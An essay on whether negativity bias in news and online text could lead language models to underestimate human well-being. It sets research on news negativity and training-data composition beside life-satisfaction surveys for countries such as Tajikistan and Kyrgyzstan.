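# Negativity bias in news and online text and AI estimates of human well-being

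## The question and the argument behind it

Negativity bias is people's tendency to attend to, remember and weigh bad information more than equally strong good information. The bias seems to carry over into writing, since conflict, disaster and complaint are more likely to make news than an ordinary day. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, much of it from the internet, and people now ask them how others live. If that text overrepresents what goes wrong, the models may underestimate how well people's lives are going.

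Tajikistan is a poor, mountainous country in Central Asia. Someone who knew it only from English-language writing would probably have read about poverty, men leaving to work in Russia, and fighting on the border with Kyrgyzstan, because those are what prompt foreign reporters and aid agencies to write about it. If asked whether most people in Tajikistan are satisfied with their lives, that person could reasonably guess that they are not.

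Survey interviewers question people whether or not anything newsworthy has happened to them. For the World Values Survey (2024), an international programme of surveys on beliefs and values, 1,200 people in Tajikistan rated their satisfaction with life in 2020 from 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Of these, 1,060 (about 88%) chose 6 or higher, including 393 who chose 10.

The catalogue's editors warn that these figures are counts of cases in a file and cannot stand as statistics for the whole population. In neighbouring Kyrgyzstan, where the World Values Survey (2024) asked the same question, 703 of 1,200 people chose the top score, a share so high that it may reflect local habits of answering ten-point questions as well as how people live. Guessing low for a poor country has some basis, since people in richer countries do tend to report higher satisfaction than people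 in poorer ones, according to Our World in Data's *Happiness and Life Satisfaction*. But a country can score below the world average while most of its people are on the satisfied side of the scale, and news readers have little way of finding that out.

University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes an audit in which Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham ran 20.3 million queries asking ChatGPT to compare places, including on where people are happier. A further difficulty, they point out, is that training data favour places with extensive English-language coverage, so text about Tajikistan may be scarce as well as negative.

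### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model to predict text, and it can then answer questions and give advice. In the first stage of building one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet. They filter out duplicates and some harmful material, and try to improve the balance of topics and sources.

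In the next step, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts how it continues. When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called weights, so that similar predictions will be better next time. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The resulting model, before any further training, is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so given the question about Tajikistan, it might produce an answer, a second question, or the opening of a news report. Pretraining only compares the model's predictions with what somebody wrote and never checks whether the text is true.

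Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. The reward may depend on human preferences between answers or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) relays an account in which pretraining teaches a model many characters, based on the kinds of people who write, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

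The prompt is the text a user gives the finished model. The company running the product may add its own instructions, along with web search or a database of recent facts. An answer about Tajikistan can therefore depend on the web text in the model's training data, post-training, the wording of the question, or a page the system just looked up.

### The argument in five steps

A welfare belief is what a person or model takes to be true about how well people's lives are going. Lopez-Sola and colleagues offer a modest sense of "belief" for models, in which a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. This definition leaves open whether anything in the model resembles human conviction. The argument follows, with the evidence that would test each step.

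1. **Text over-represents what goes badly.** Researchers can test this by comparing how often good and bad events appear in a sample of text with how often they occur according to surveys and official records.
2. **Models form welfare beliefs from what text says and how often it says it.** The test is to train copies of one model on texts that differ only in how darkly, or how often, they describe the same lives, and then to ask each copy about other lives.
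3. **Nothing later in training corrects the skew.** Putting the same questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it would show whether post-training moves the answers closer to the survey figures.
4. **Therefore models underestimate well-being.** Researchers can set a model's estimates beside survey results for the same people or countries and count the misses in each direction.
5. **Advice built on that estimate is worse.** Evidence would come from giving a model the same requests with and without accurate figures, and finding out which advice serves people better.

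The claim about text concerns all the text a model is trained on, and news is only part of that. Reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them, can also skew text toward the positive, since advertisements, company reports and holiday posts leave out much that is unpleasant. The claim depends on the balance of the whole training set after developers have filtered it, and developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to check.

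It is hard to test whether a model has picked up a belief from text, because it could pick up a gloomy tone without a gloomy belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how one might separate the two, although it studies beliefs about the self. The team wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believes one of the three opposites. They trained a separate version of the same model on each of the six sets, which covered identical events and differed only in the belief behind the reactions. Then they gave every version a questionnaire of 96 situations, most of which covered things other than immediate reactions, such as how the respondent copes or explains what happened.

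Wu and colleagues worked out in advance what each explanation would predict. If a model had learned only the wording of the reactions, its other answers should change in no particular direction. If it had learned a negative register, all three negative beliefs should rise together. If it had learned the belief, its answers should move towards that belief more than towards the others. A similar experiment on welfare would describe the same villages or year in both bleak and neutral terms, then ask for numbers about places the texts never mentioned. A model that had learned only the register might write a bleak paragraph about Tajikistan and still give the right percentage.

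There is also an obvious objection to the second step. The training text contains survey reports, encyclopaedia articles and essays complaining that the news is too gloomy. A model that has learned to predict all of these has the information it needs to answer correctly, but it is unclear which parts of the training text its answer draws on.

In post-training, a developer could reward a model for matching survey figures, much as developers now reward correct arithmetic. Training on human preferences is a less certain remedy, because raters who think the world is in a bad way may favour answers that agree with them. Post-training could also introduce a skew that the web text lacked, for example by training a model to emphasise risks. Researchers would therefore have to examine the base model as well before attributing an assistant's gloomy estimates to web text.

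The conclusion that AI models underestimate well-being could be true even if the reasons given for it were wrong. A model that estimated life satisfaction only from national income would guess too low for much of Latin America, where, according to Our World in Data, people report higher well-being than those in other countries at a comparable level of development. Negative news would not have caused this error. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of what caused it, so the earlier premises need to be tested separately.

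The last step, from estimate to advice, depends heavily on what the user wants. An assistant's view of human welfare won't affect its help with a spreadsheet, but it could well affect its answer to a charity asking what a district lacks, or to a young couple asking whether it is right to have children. Lopez-Sola and colleagues imagine two equally helpful assistants, one that treats human nature as good and one that treats it as selfish. If a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the first may encourage forgiveness and the second may advise caution. Which advice is better depends on the person who behaved badly, so a difference in advice doesn't by itself show harm. The fifth premise also needs evidence that the gloomier answer turns out worse.

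### Four things a test can measure

Studies of whether models are "too negative" measure different things. The table gives an example of each. Extreme poverty here means living below the World Bank's international poverty line.

| What the test measures | Example question | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about a level | What share of the world's people live in extreme poverty? | Official statistics for one year |
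| A belief about a trend | Has that share risen or fallen over thirty years? | The same statistics over time |
| An estimate for an individual or country | Where would a 40-year-old teacher in Tajikistan place her life on a scale from 0 to 10? | What people say in surveys |
| A general outlook | Is the world safe or dangerous? | How people answer the same question |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might estimate roughly the right number of people in extreme poverty and still output that the number is rising. It might rank countries correctly but misjudge the teacher, because she differs from the average Tajik in ways that matter to her. It might also describe the world as dangerous even when all its statistics are correct.

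Tests of levels and trends are usually quizzes. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes one from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that teaches global statistics. It has 365 questions on the UN Sustainable Development Goals and other global issues, such as whether North America produces 14%, 28% or 42% of the world's waste. Gapminder puts every question in 108 wordings, because a model's answer can change with the wording. Three AI models then mark each response as correct, wrong, very wrong or indecisive. These marks show how often and how badly a chatbot errs. To find gloom, a researcher also has to count directional errors, which means sorting the mistakes by whether they make the world look worse or better than it is, because a model could get half the questions wrong without leaning either way.

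An estimate of well-being for a person or country can be compared with a number, typically a life evaluation, which is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. This makes the size and direction of an error easy to see. Deciding how far to trust the number itself is harder, as the Kyrgyz answers suggest.

General outlook has no target in that sense. Psychologists measure it through primal world beliefs, which are very general beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave language models an 18-item questionnaire on these beliefs that 5,171 adults had already answered, so a model's score can be compared with the distribution of human scores. A model that scores below the human average differs from people, but no official statistic can show that it is mistaken, and people themselves may be too hopeful or too gloomy.

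### Complaint as evidence of what people want

The negative slant of the written record has a more practical significance for some AI researchers, who hope to build systems that learn what people want instead of following a fixed goal. In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) describes such a system as playing an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to help a person. The machine starts out uncertain about what the person values and learns from what people do. Because it is uncertain, it acts cautiously, defers to requests and allows people to switch it off. Russell counts books and other writing as evidence of what people value, and he calls the written record of humanity "a record of humans doing things and other people being upset about it".

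That record contains a lot of information about people's preferences, but it is lopsided. Villagers write to a newspaper when their pump breaks, and readers learn that they want water, but nobody writes about a pump that works. A system trained only on the letters would learn a lot about what people lack and very little about what they already have and would hate to lose. It could underestimate how good life in the villages is, and it could damage something valuable while fixing something else.

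Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) address the second mistake in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. They argue that people forget to state such wishes because the world already satisfies them. They propose that the robot infer these wishes from the state of the room. Alice has been walking around in it for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

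In formal terms, the robot sees the present state of the room, *s*₀, and considers possible sets of values, θ, that Alice might hold. For each θ it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to this state, and it picks the θ that makes the state most likely:

θ* = argmax ln *p*(*s*₀ | θ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless person would have broken the vase by now nine times out of ten, and a careful person never would. The vase is then ten times as likely to be unbroken if Alice is careful than if she is careless, so the robot learns something about Alice from seeing it intact, even though she has said nothing.

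A model that has only read text cannot observe people's lives directly. Surveys and official statistics are perhaps the nearest substitute, since they record working pumps as well as broken ones. Another approach is to allow for the habits of the people who produce the evidence. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents (2015)* describes a method for inferring a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their choices, on the ground that people depart from ideal choice in systematic ways. Applied to writing, the same idea would treat a complaint as the product of both a real lack and a tendency to write about lacks. The paper also warns that a few observed choices are often consistent with more than one set of preferences.

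Silence is also ambiguous. Shah and colleagues include a room in which the vase stands far from any path Alice would have taken. Their robot can't infer her wishes from the fact that the vase is intact, and it breaks the vase. Similarly, people who never complain online may be content, or they may have no internet connection or no hope that anyone will answer.

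## How far news and online text over-represent bad events

Studies of negative news usually measure how often bad events appear in writing without checking how often they happen. They also count different things as negative, so readers can easily mistake a finding about headline wording for one about which events get covered.

### Five meanings of negative news

For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) showed people in 17 countries real television news stories, including one about a fire in Chimbote, Peru. The table uses a similar, hypothetical fire in another town to distinguish five things that people often confuse when discussing negative news.

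| Notion | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of bad events | Editors cover a larger share of bad events than of good or ordinary ones | The fire makes the news, and the towns that did not burn do not |
| Negative tone | The wording is darker than the facts require | A headline calls a fire that hurt nobody a "night of horror" |
| Audience preference (negativity bias proper) | People notice, open or remember bad news more than equally strong good news | Readers open the story about the fire and skip the one about a new school |
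| Missing slow improvements | Daily news leaves out changes too gradual to happen on any one day | House fires become rarer over twenty years, and no day's paper mentions it |
| Online complaint | People post about what went wrong more readily than about what went right | Residents post about a fire engine that came late, and nobody posts about one that came on time |

An accurate, soberly worded report of the fire involves selection without negative tone. Someone who reads a thousand such reports can overestimate how often towns burn, even though every report is true. Tone can also be negative without any bad event, as when a story about a late school bus has "chaos" in its headline. Audience preference affects text only when editors or ranking algorithms respond to it.

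### What editors choose to cover

The best evidence on selection comes from research on how newsrooms rank stories. In the studies that *Manufacturing Pessimism* reviews, very negative, large or unexpected events tend to move up the running order of a bulletin and onto front pages, and television producers consistently lead with crime and violence. This establishes that bad events get prominence, but not how many comparable good events the editors passed over. Counting those would require a list of everything that happened, reported or not. Official records come close to such a list for a few things, such as deaths and recorded crimes, so a researcher could work out the reporting bias for these directly.

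*News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* (University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, 2019), an account of the experiment by Soroka and colleagues, calls good news "nearly synonymous with the absence of news". Slow improvements are the clearest case. If child deaths in a country halve over thirty years, the average daily change is about one eleven-thousandth of the total, and no reporter can write a story about that. The improvement may appear in the news once a year, when an agency publishes its figures, while each local tragedy gets a story on the day. This argument rests more on how daily news works than on any count of missing stories. Sentiment analysis, the automatic scoring of text as positive or negative, can't provide that count because it only scores text that exists.

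### Clicks and headlines

Upworthy, a website that spread its stories through social media, ran experiments to choose its headlines. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, which compared 53,699 headlines. It used a fixed word list to count positive words, such as "beautiful", and negative words, such as "awful".

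In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39% of viewers, so one more negative word would add about 32 clicks per 100,000 viewers. The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy. Sad words raised the click rate. Joyful words lowered it, and so did words associated with fear, contrary to the team's prediction. The result for anger was inconclusive.

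Upworthy assigned headlines at random, and all the headlines in a test belonged to the same story, so this is strong evidence that more negative wording attracts readers. The tests don't show which events Upworthy chose to cover. The headlines were not especially negative overall, since 2.83% of their words were positive and 2.62% were negative. Those figures include headlines that lost their tests, so the ones Upworthy went on to use may have been more negative. They also include errors from the word list, which counts "kind" as positive in "kind of important". Two other word lists gave similar results for clicks.

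Soroka and colleagues tested for the same preference in physiological reactions. They showed seven BBC news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries while sensors recorded their pulse and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative stories, but individuals differed a great deal. *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries. Dubèl's team repeated part of the experiment in the Netherlands with 97 people and four of the clips. They found an effect less than half the original size, which could have been due to chance, although pooling the two sets of data still gave a small effect in the expected direction. Participants in the Dutch study reported feeling more aroused by the positive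 clips than by the negative ones.

Even a small preference among readers for negative headlines gives editors who can see click counts a reason to write more of them. US headlines became more negative in the years when headline testing spread. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, collected 23 million headlines that 47 popular US outlets published between 2000 and 2019. They used an automatic classifier to label each headline as positive or negative. The average score fell over the two decades, apparently faster after 2010. By a second classifier's emotion labels, the share of angry headlines doubled, the share of fearful ones rose by 150%, and the share of emotionally neutral ones fell by 30%. The pattern was similar among the 18 outlets with headlines for the whole period, so the arrival of new outlets such as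 Breitbart does not explain it.

Rozado and colleagues report that average headline sentiment changed by −314%. This is the change in an average score that can be positive or negative, so it does not mean that negative headlines tripled. The percentage can be very large simply because the score started near zero. For example, using invented numbers, a fall from 0.10 to −0.214 is a change of −314%.

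The labels are rough. On a sample of headlines, the sentiment classifier agreed with human raters 75% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 80% of the time. For emotions, the classifier agreed with raters 39% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 36% of the time. Random errors in the labels largely cancel out in averages over hundreds of thousands of headlines a year, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single label. The cause of the trend is less clear. Rozado and colleagues speculate that outlets learned what spreads after Facebook added its "like" button and Twitter its "retweet" button in 2009. Editors might also have picked worse events to cover, or worse events might have happened, and headlines alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

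### Six million Facebook posts

A falling average does not show what share of news is negative. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) studied 6,081,134 Facebook posts from 97 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain, and estimated that only about 12.6% were negative. The posts date from January 2020 to April 2024, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic and much of the war in Ukraine.

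The team trained a classifier on posts that people had labelled. A post counted as negative if it reported a bad event, described an event in negative language, or both. All other posts counted as non-negative, so the remaining 87% includes neutral posts as well as good news. The 12.6% is a statistical estimate for a typical post from a typical outlet on a typical day. In the raw data, where outlets that post more count for more, the share was 14.8%, and it ranged from 10.7% in the United States to 19.7% in France. Political posts were neither more nor less negative than posts about sport, celebrities or the weather.

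Negative posts also drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no clear difference in shares. This appears to contradict the Upworthy result.

| Study | Text | What counts as negative | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | Rival headlines for the same story on one website, 2013–2015 | Words on a fixed list | Each negative word raises clicks by 2.3% |
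| Rozado and colleagues | Headlines from 47 US outlets, 2000–2019 | A classifier's choice between positive and negative | Average sentiment falls |
| Talaga and colleagues | Facebook posts from 97 outlets in six countries, 2020–2024 | A classifier's label for bad events, negative wording or both | 12.6% of posts are negative, and they get fewer reactions and comments |

The two engagement results can both be true because Robertson and colleagues compared different headlines for the same story, whereas Talaga and colleagues compared different stories. Someone might open a report of a bus crash because the headline sounds awful, but still be less likely to press "like" on it than on a football win. Clicks are also private, unlike comments. The Facebook data counted all reactions together, including "love" and "angry", so a larger drop in likes could have masked an increase in anger.

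Talaga and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the breadth of their sample. The effect of negativity varied between outlets, even in direction, so findings from a single publisher such as Upworthy may not hold for others. But their comparison is correlational. A negative post may get fewer comments because of its subject, and the same outlet might still gain clicks by rewording it.

Findings on sharing differ for a similar reason. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) studied links to news articles that users posted themselves, while Talaga and colleagues counted how often people reshared news outlets' own posts.

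Estimates of the share of news that is negative are harder to reconcile. Soroka and colleagues describe news that seeks an audience as "predominantly negative" around the world, which does not fit a figure of 12.6%. Talaga and colleagues themselves cite an analysis by Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020) that classed 91% of US news stories about COVID-19, and 54% of those from elsewhere, as negative. A pandemic is an unusually grim subject, but much of the gap may come from how negative a story must be for each study to count it.

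How much negativity a study finds depends heavily on where it draws the line. *Monitoring Canada's Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis* applied two sentiment tools to the same headlines. The tools' monthly averages moved together, with a correlation of 0.81, but one tool gave the lower score in 57 of 58 months. Human judges can disagree even more. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had two trained annotators search 50 news articles, on subjects such as migration and the war in Ukraine, for passages that could trigger a reader's negativity bias. One annotator found such passages in 24 articles and the other in 11. After a third person settled the disagreements, the total was 23. Six language models given the same task marked 39 articles on average, so researchers who use such models may overestimate negativity.

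The choice of outlets also affects the result. *News source bias and sentiment on social media* reports that how much emotional content an outlet posts depends on how politically biased it is. For these reasons, a trend within one study, measured with one tool on a fixed set of outlets, is more reliable than a comparison of levels between studies.

Even if the 12.6% figure were exact, it would not show whether news over-represents bad events. Suppose a local newspaper covers every house fire in town, along with football scores, weather forecasts and planning decisions, and perhaps one article in twenty is negative. The paper still reports all of the fires and almost none of the evenings without one, so a reader who judged the danger from its pages would overestimate it. The football scores do not correct this error, because they carry no information about fires. A belief about how well people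 live depends on the balance of good and bad within text about how people live, which none of these studies measures separately.

The evidence supports fairly well the claim that news outlets select bad events disproportionately, although we can't tell from these figures how large the skew is. The claim that news is negative in tone has weaker support. US headlines have become more negative, but most posts from news outlets are not negative, even when accurate reports of bad events are counted as negative.

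### Where the written record is cheerful

Ordinary language, by contrast, favours positive words. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the "Pollyanna hypothesis", that people use positive words more often and more readily than negative ones. In *Positivity of the English Language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) examined people's positivity ratings of more than 10,000 of the most common English words and found a clear bias towards positive words in four large collections of text. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) found the same bias in 24 collections across 10 languages.

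Scores for single words are a poor guide to whether the events described are good or bad. For example, "Rescuers had hoped to save the family" contains several pleasant words but probably describes a death. Dodds and colleagues cautioned, in a passage quoted in *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature*, that the bias "in no way asserts all natural texts will skew positive". Their result is still evidence against a simple version of the premise, that text is negative throughout.

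Social media as a whole also looks more positive than its reputation suggests. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites earlier work that found more positive than negative emotion on Twitter. This makes sense if many people use such sites to make a good impression, since they are likely to announce a wedding or a new job more readily than a debt. Advertisers have an even clearer reason to be positive, and a hotel won't mention a broken lift on its website.

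Product reviews could lean either way, because delighted and furious buyers both have something to write about, while a buyer whose kettle works as expected has little reason to write. Complaints collect in particular places. A forum for people with faulty boilers will contain mostly faults, because people go there for help, and someone who knew boilers only from that forum would think them unreliable. It would take a count across many kinds of site to find out whether complaint outweighs praise in online discussion generally. The evidence on emotion in tweets suggests that complaint may not outweigh praise. The premise is therefore doubtful as a general statement about social media, though it may well hold for some forums and subjects.

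Cheerful text may also fail to offset gloomy text, because the two tend to be about different things. Advertisements praise products, and personal posts show the writer's own life at its best, while much bad news is about strangers. Even a large number of happy holiday posts contain little information about whether people in another country have enough to eat. The written record could therefore be too positive about people's own lives and too negative about everyone else's, a bias that many people roughly share.

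### News as a share of training text

Some collections of text for language models consist entirely of news. The One Billion Word Benchmark, which researchers long used to measure how well models predict text, contains single sentences from news articles gathered in 2011. One of them reads "At least 101 people were killed in the blasts." The sentences are shuffled, so the surrounding text doesn't indicate where the blasts happened or how unusual they were. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo et al., 2021) criticises the benchmark partly because news collected at one moment carries the biases of the reporting at that time.

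Developers of large models draw on much broader sources. A common one is Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages that supplied training text for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Ngo and colleagues trained small models on Common Crawl pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on the news sentences from 2011. Models trained on later pages predicted those sentences worse. The date and the mixture of genres of the web text therefore both affect how closely a model's predictions fit the news of a given year.

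How much news matters to the whole can be put in a simple formula. Let *n* be the share of news in a training set, *b*ₙ the share of news passages that are negative, and *b*ᵣ the share of negative passages in the rest. The negative share of the whole set is

*b* = *n* × *b*ₙ + (1 − *n*) × *b*ᵣ

If news makes up 10% of the text and 5% of everything else is negative (both invented figures), and 14.8% of news is negative (the raw share from the Facebook study), then about 6% of all the text is negative. Doubling the negative share of news would raise that total only to about 7.5%, whereas doubling the negative share of the other text would raise it to about 10.5%. Unless news is a much larger part of the mixture than this, the total depends mostly on text from shops, manuals, forums, encyclopaedias and personal pages, which the headline studies do not cover.

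Researchers can estimate *n* for an open collection such as Common Crawl by sorting a sample of pages by type. The value may differ for a finished training set. A wire story that appears on forty sites counts forty times unless the developer removes the copies, and a developer who filters for well-edited prose may end up with a larger share of news than the web has. Labeling each type of page for negativity would then give *b*, but *b* describes only the text and would still have to be compared with surveys and official records.

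An average over the whole web may also be the wrong figure for many questions. One clip in the experiment by Soroka and colleagues described food shortages in Niger. English-language pages about Niger, like those about Tajikistan, probably include few local shop websites, wedding announcements or restaurant reviews, so news and aid appeals could make up a far larger share of them than of the web as a whole. The premise that online text over-represents bad events is unproven for the whole web and may be false, though it is more plausible for text about poor and distant countries.

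## What surveys and statistics say about how people's lives are going

Whether text about Niger or Tajikistan is too bleak depends on how people there live. The best available evidence comes from surveys that ask them how their lives are going and from statistics on what they can afford and how long they live. Both have weaknesses, since survey results depend on how people use a numerical scale and poverty counts depend on where economists set the poverty line.

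### Ladders, satisfaction and yesterday's feelings

The best-known life evaluation question is the Cantril ladder, which the polling company Gallup asks people in about 140 countries for its World Poll. Respondents imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life for them, and say where they stand now. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the World Happiness Report chapter that ranks countries, averages the answers over three years, typically with around 1,000 respondents per country each year.

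Other questions sound similar but measure something slightly different.

| Measure | What interviewers ask, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder (Gallup) | Where do you stand between the worst and the best possible life for you? | 0 to 10 |
| Life satisfaction (World Values Survey) | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? | 1 to 10 |
| General happiness (World Values Survey) | All in all, how happy are you? | Four options, from very happy to not at all happy |
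| Daily emotion (Gallup) | Did you feel this emotion during a lot of yesterday? | Yes or no for each emotion |

Helliwell and colleagues turn answers about emotions into two scores between 0 and 1. Positive affect is the share of "yes" answers to questions about laughter, enjoyment, and learning or doing something interesting. Negative affect is the share of "yes" answers to questions about worry, sadness, and anger.

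A hypothetical teacher in Tajikistan, whose children are at school and whose house is finished, puts herself on step 8 of the ladder. But her son had a fever yesterday, and she was worried and sad. She didn't laugh or enjoy herself, though she did read something interesting about fevers, so she scores one third for positive affect and two thirds for negative affect. Her brother has no job and puts himself on step 3, but he spent yesterday joking with friends and scores 1 for positive affect and 0 for negative. A researcher would have to decide what "happier" means before saying which of them is happier.

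Helliwell and colleagues prefer the ladder for comparing countries because its scores vary more from country to country and depend less on the events of one day. National income helps predict a country's average ladder score but does not significantly predict how often its people laugh or worry.

Even two questions about life as a whole can give different pictures of one country. On the ladder, Tajikistan averages 5.59 for 2023–2025, which is 88th of 147 countries. In the 2020 World Values Survey, its average life satisfaction was at least 6.7 on a 1–10 scale, or about 6.4 when rescaled to 0–10. Of the 1,200 respondents, 393 chose 10 and 667 chose 6 to 9, and the average would be 6.7 even if all 667 had chosen 6 and the remaining 140 had chosen 1. These are raw counts from a different year, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. One possible reason is that the image of a ladder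 makes people think about money and status. Our teacher could be quite satisfied with her life and still place herself well below the top of the ladder.

Most respondents in Kyrgyzstan gave the top satisfaction score, but the country's average ladder score is only 6.05. If Kyrgyz respondents just liked extreme answers, the ladder score would probably be much higher too. Something about the satisfaction question, or how interviewers asked it, seems a more likely explanation.

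### How people rate their lives now

Finland has the highest ladder average, 7.76, and Afghanistan the lowest, 1.45. The top 20 countries fall within one point of each other, so a small change in a country's average can move it many places in the ranking. Some countries rank higher or lower than their income would suggest. Costa Rica is fourth, at 7.44. Niger averages 4.94, above India at 4.54 and far above Botswana at 3.46, although Botswana is much richer.

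Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives* reports a median country score of 5.9 in 2024, a little above the middle of the 0-to-10 ladder. In the World Values Survey conducted between 2017 and 2022, more than four in five people across the participating countries said they were very or quite happy.

Gallup also sorts people into three groups by the step they are on now and the step they expect to be on in five years. Someone who gives at least 7 for the present and at least 8 for the future is "thriving". Someone who gives 4 or lower for both is "suffering". Everyone else is "struggling", including some fairly comfortable people, such as someone on step 9 who expects to be on step 7 after retiring.

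In the median country in 2024, 33% of adults were thriving and 7% were suffering. Counting every person equally, rather than every country, lowers the thriving share to 28%, because populous countries such as India then matter more. The regional differences are large:

| Region | Thriving in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 49% |
| Northern America | 49% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 45% |
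| Western Europe | 42% |
| Eastern and Southern Europe | 37% |
| East Asia | 34% |
| Post-Soviet Eurasia | 33% |
| Southeast Asia | 32% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15% |
| South Asia | 11% |

To see what goes along with these differences, Helliwell and colleagues fitted an equation to 2,365 national averages from 155 countries:

ladder = 0.297 × ln(income per person) + 2.82 × support + 0.035 × healthy life expectancy + 1.546 × freedom + 0.339 × generosity − 0.662 × corruption + terms for the year and a constant

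"Support" is the share of people who have someone to count on in trouble, and "freedom" is the share who are satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, a country with twice the income of another tends to score about 0.2 points higher on the ladder, other things being equal. A country where the share of people with someone to count on is ten percentage points higher tends to score about 0.28 points higher. These are associations, and they may arise partly because happier people find it easier to make friends or earn money. Together the six factors account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in ladder scores. Latin American countries still score about half a point higher than the equation predicts, possibly because of their family and social life.

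### Who has gained and who has lost

Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, average life evaluations rose significantly in 79 of the 136 countries with data for both periods and fell significantly in 41. Most of the 21 countries that gained a point or more are in Central and Eastern Europe, where Serbia, Bulgaria and Georgia were among the biggest gainers. China, Viet Nam and Togo also made large gains. Eight countries, most of them in or near war zones, lost more than a point: Afghanistan, Malawi, Lebanon, Jordan, Venezuela, Botswana, Egypt and Yemen.

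The worldwide share of people who are thriving has risen too, from a low of 21% in 2009 to 29% in 2023, according to Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index*. The share was 28% in 2024, a drop that sampling error could explain.

Average life ratings have fallen significantly in fifteen rich Western countries and risen significantly in four, though they remain high. The falls are steepest among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, who now rate their lives 0.86 points lower on average than that age group did in 2006–2010. In 85 of the 136 countries, by contrast, people under 25 rate their lives higher than that age group did then. Helliwell and colleagues find similar patterns of social media use across countries, and conclude that differences in how social media use relates to well-being do not account for the large drops in the English-speaking countries.

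More recent American surveys show the same decline. *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who are thriving is 20 points below its 2010 high. RELEVANT's *Gallup* (2026), a magazine's account of the survey, gives the shares as 64% in 2010 and 44% so far in 2026. Measuring from 2010, the group's best year, gives the largest possible fall. Qazinform's *Gen Z is becoming the least happy generation* reports that the share dropped to 39% in 2020 and recovered to 51% in 2023 before falling again. Gallup moved from telephone to web interviews during this period, but found that the method made no significant difference to the thriving share. Among Americans aged 65 and over, the share thriving rose from 38% in 2008 to 53% in 2026.

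Well-being can rise in one group while it falls in another, so a claim that it is rising has to specify the group. Headlines about unhappy young Americans and about growing satisfaction among Serbs can both be accurate.

Emotions have followed yet another course. Gallup's *State of the World’s Emotional Health 2026* (2026) gives these worldwide figures for people who felt each kind of distress during a lot of the previous day:

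| Experience | Share in 2025 | Change since 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 38% | +8 points |
| Stress | 36% | +7 points |
| Physical pain | 33% | +10 points |
| Sadness | 26% | +8 points |
| Anger | 23% | +4 points |

People in much of the world rate their lives higher than they did two decades ago but report more bad days. The invented teacher shows how that can happen to one person, but there is no settled explanation for why it has happened to so many. Trends in positive emotions have been better. Enjoyment has declined since 2006, but smiling or laughing has barely changed, and the share of people who learned or did something interesting has risen by ten percentage points. Helliwell and colleagues find that positive emotions are about twice as common as negative ones.

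The two analyses disagree about anger, which Helliwell and colleagues say has become less frequent everywhere. They use a longer starting period than 2006 alone and weight countries equally in their regional averages, which may explain some of the difference. For now, it is safer to say that worry and sadness have increased than that all negative emotions have.

### Extreme poverty and the three-dollar line

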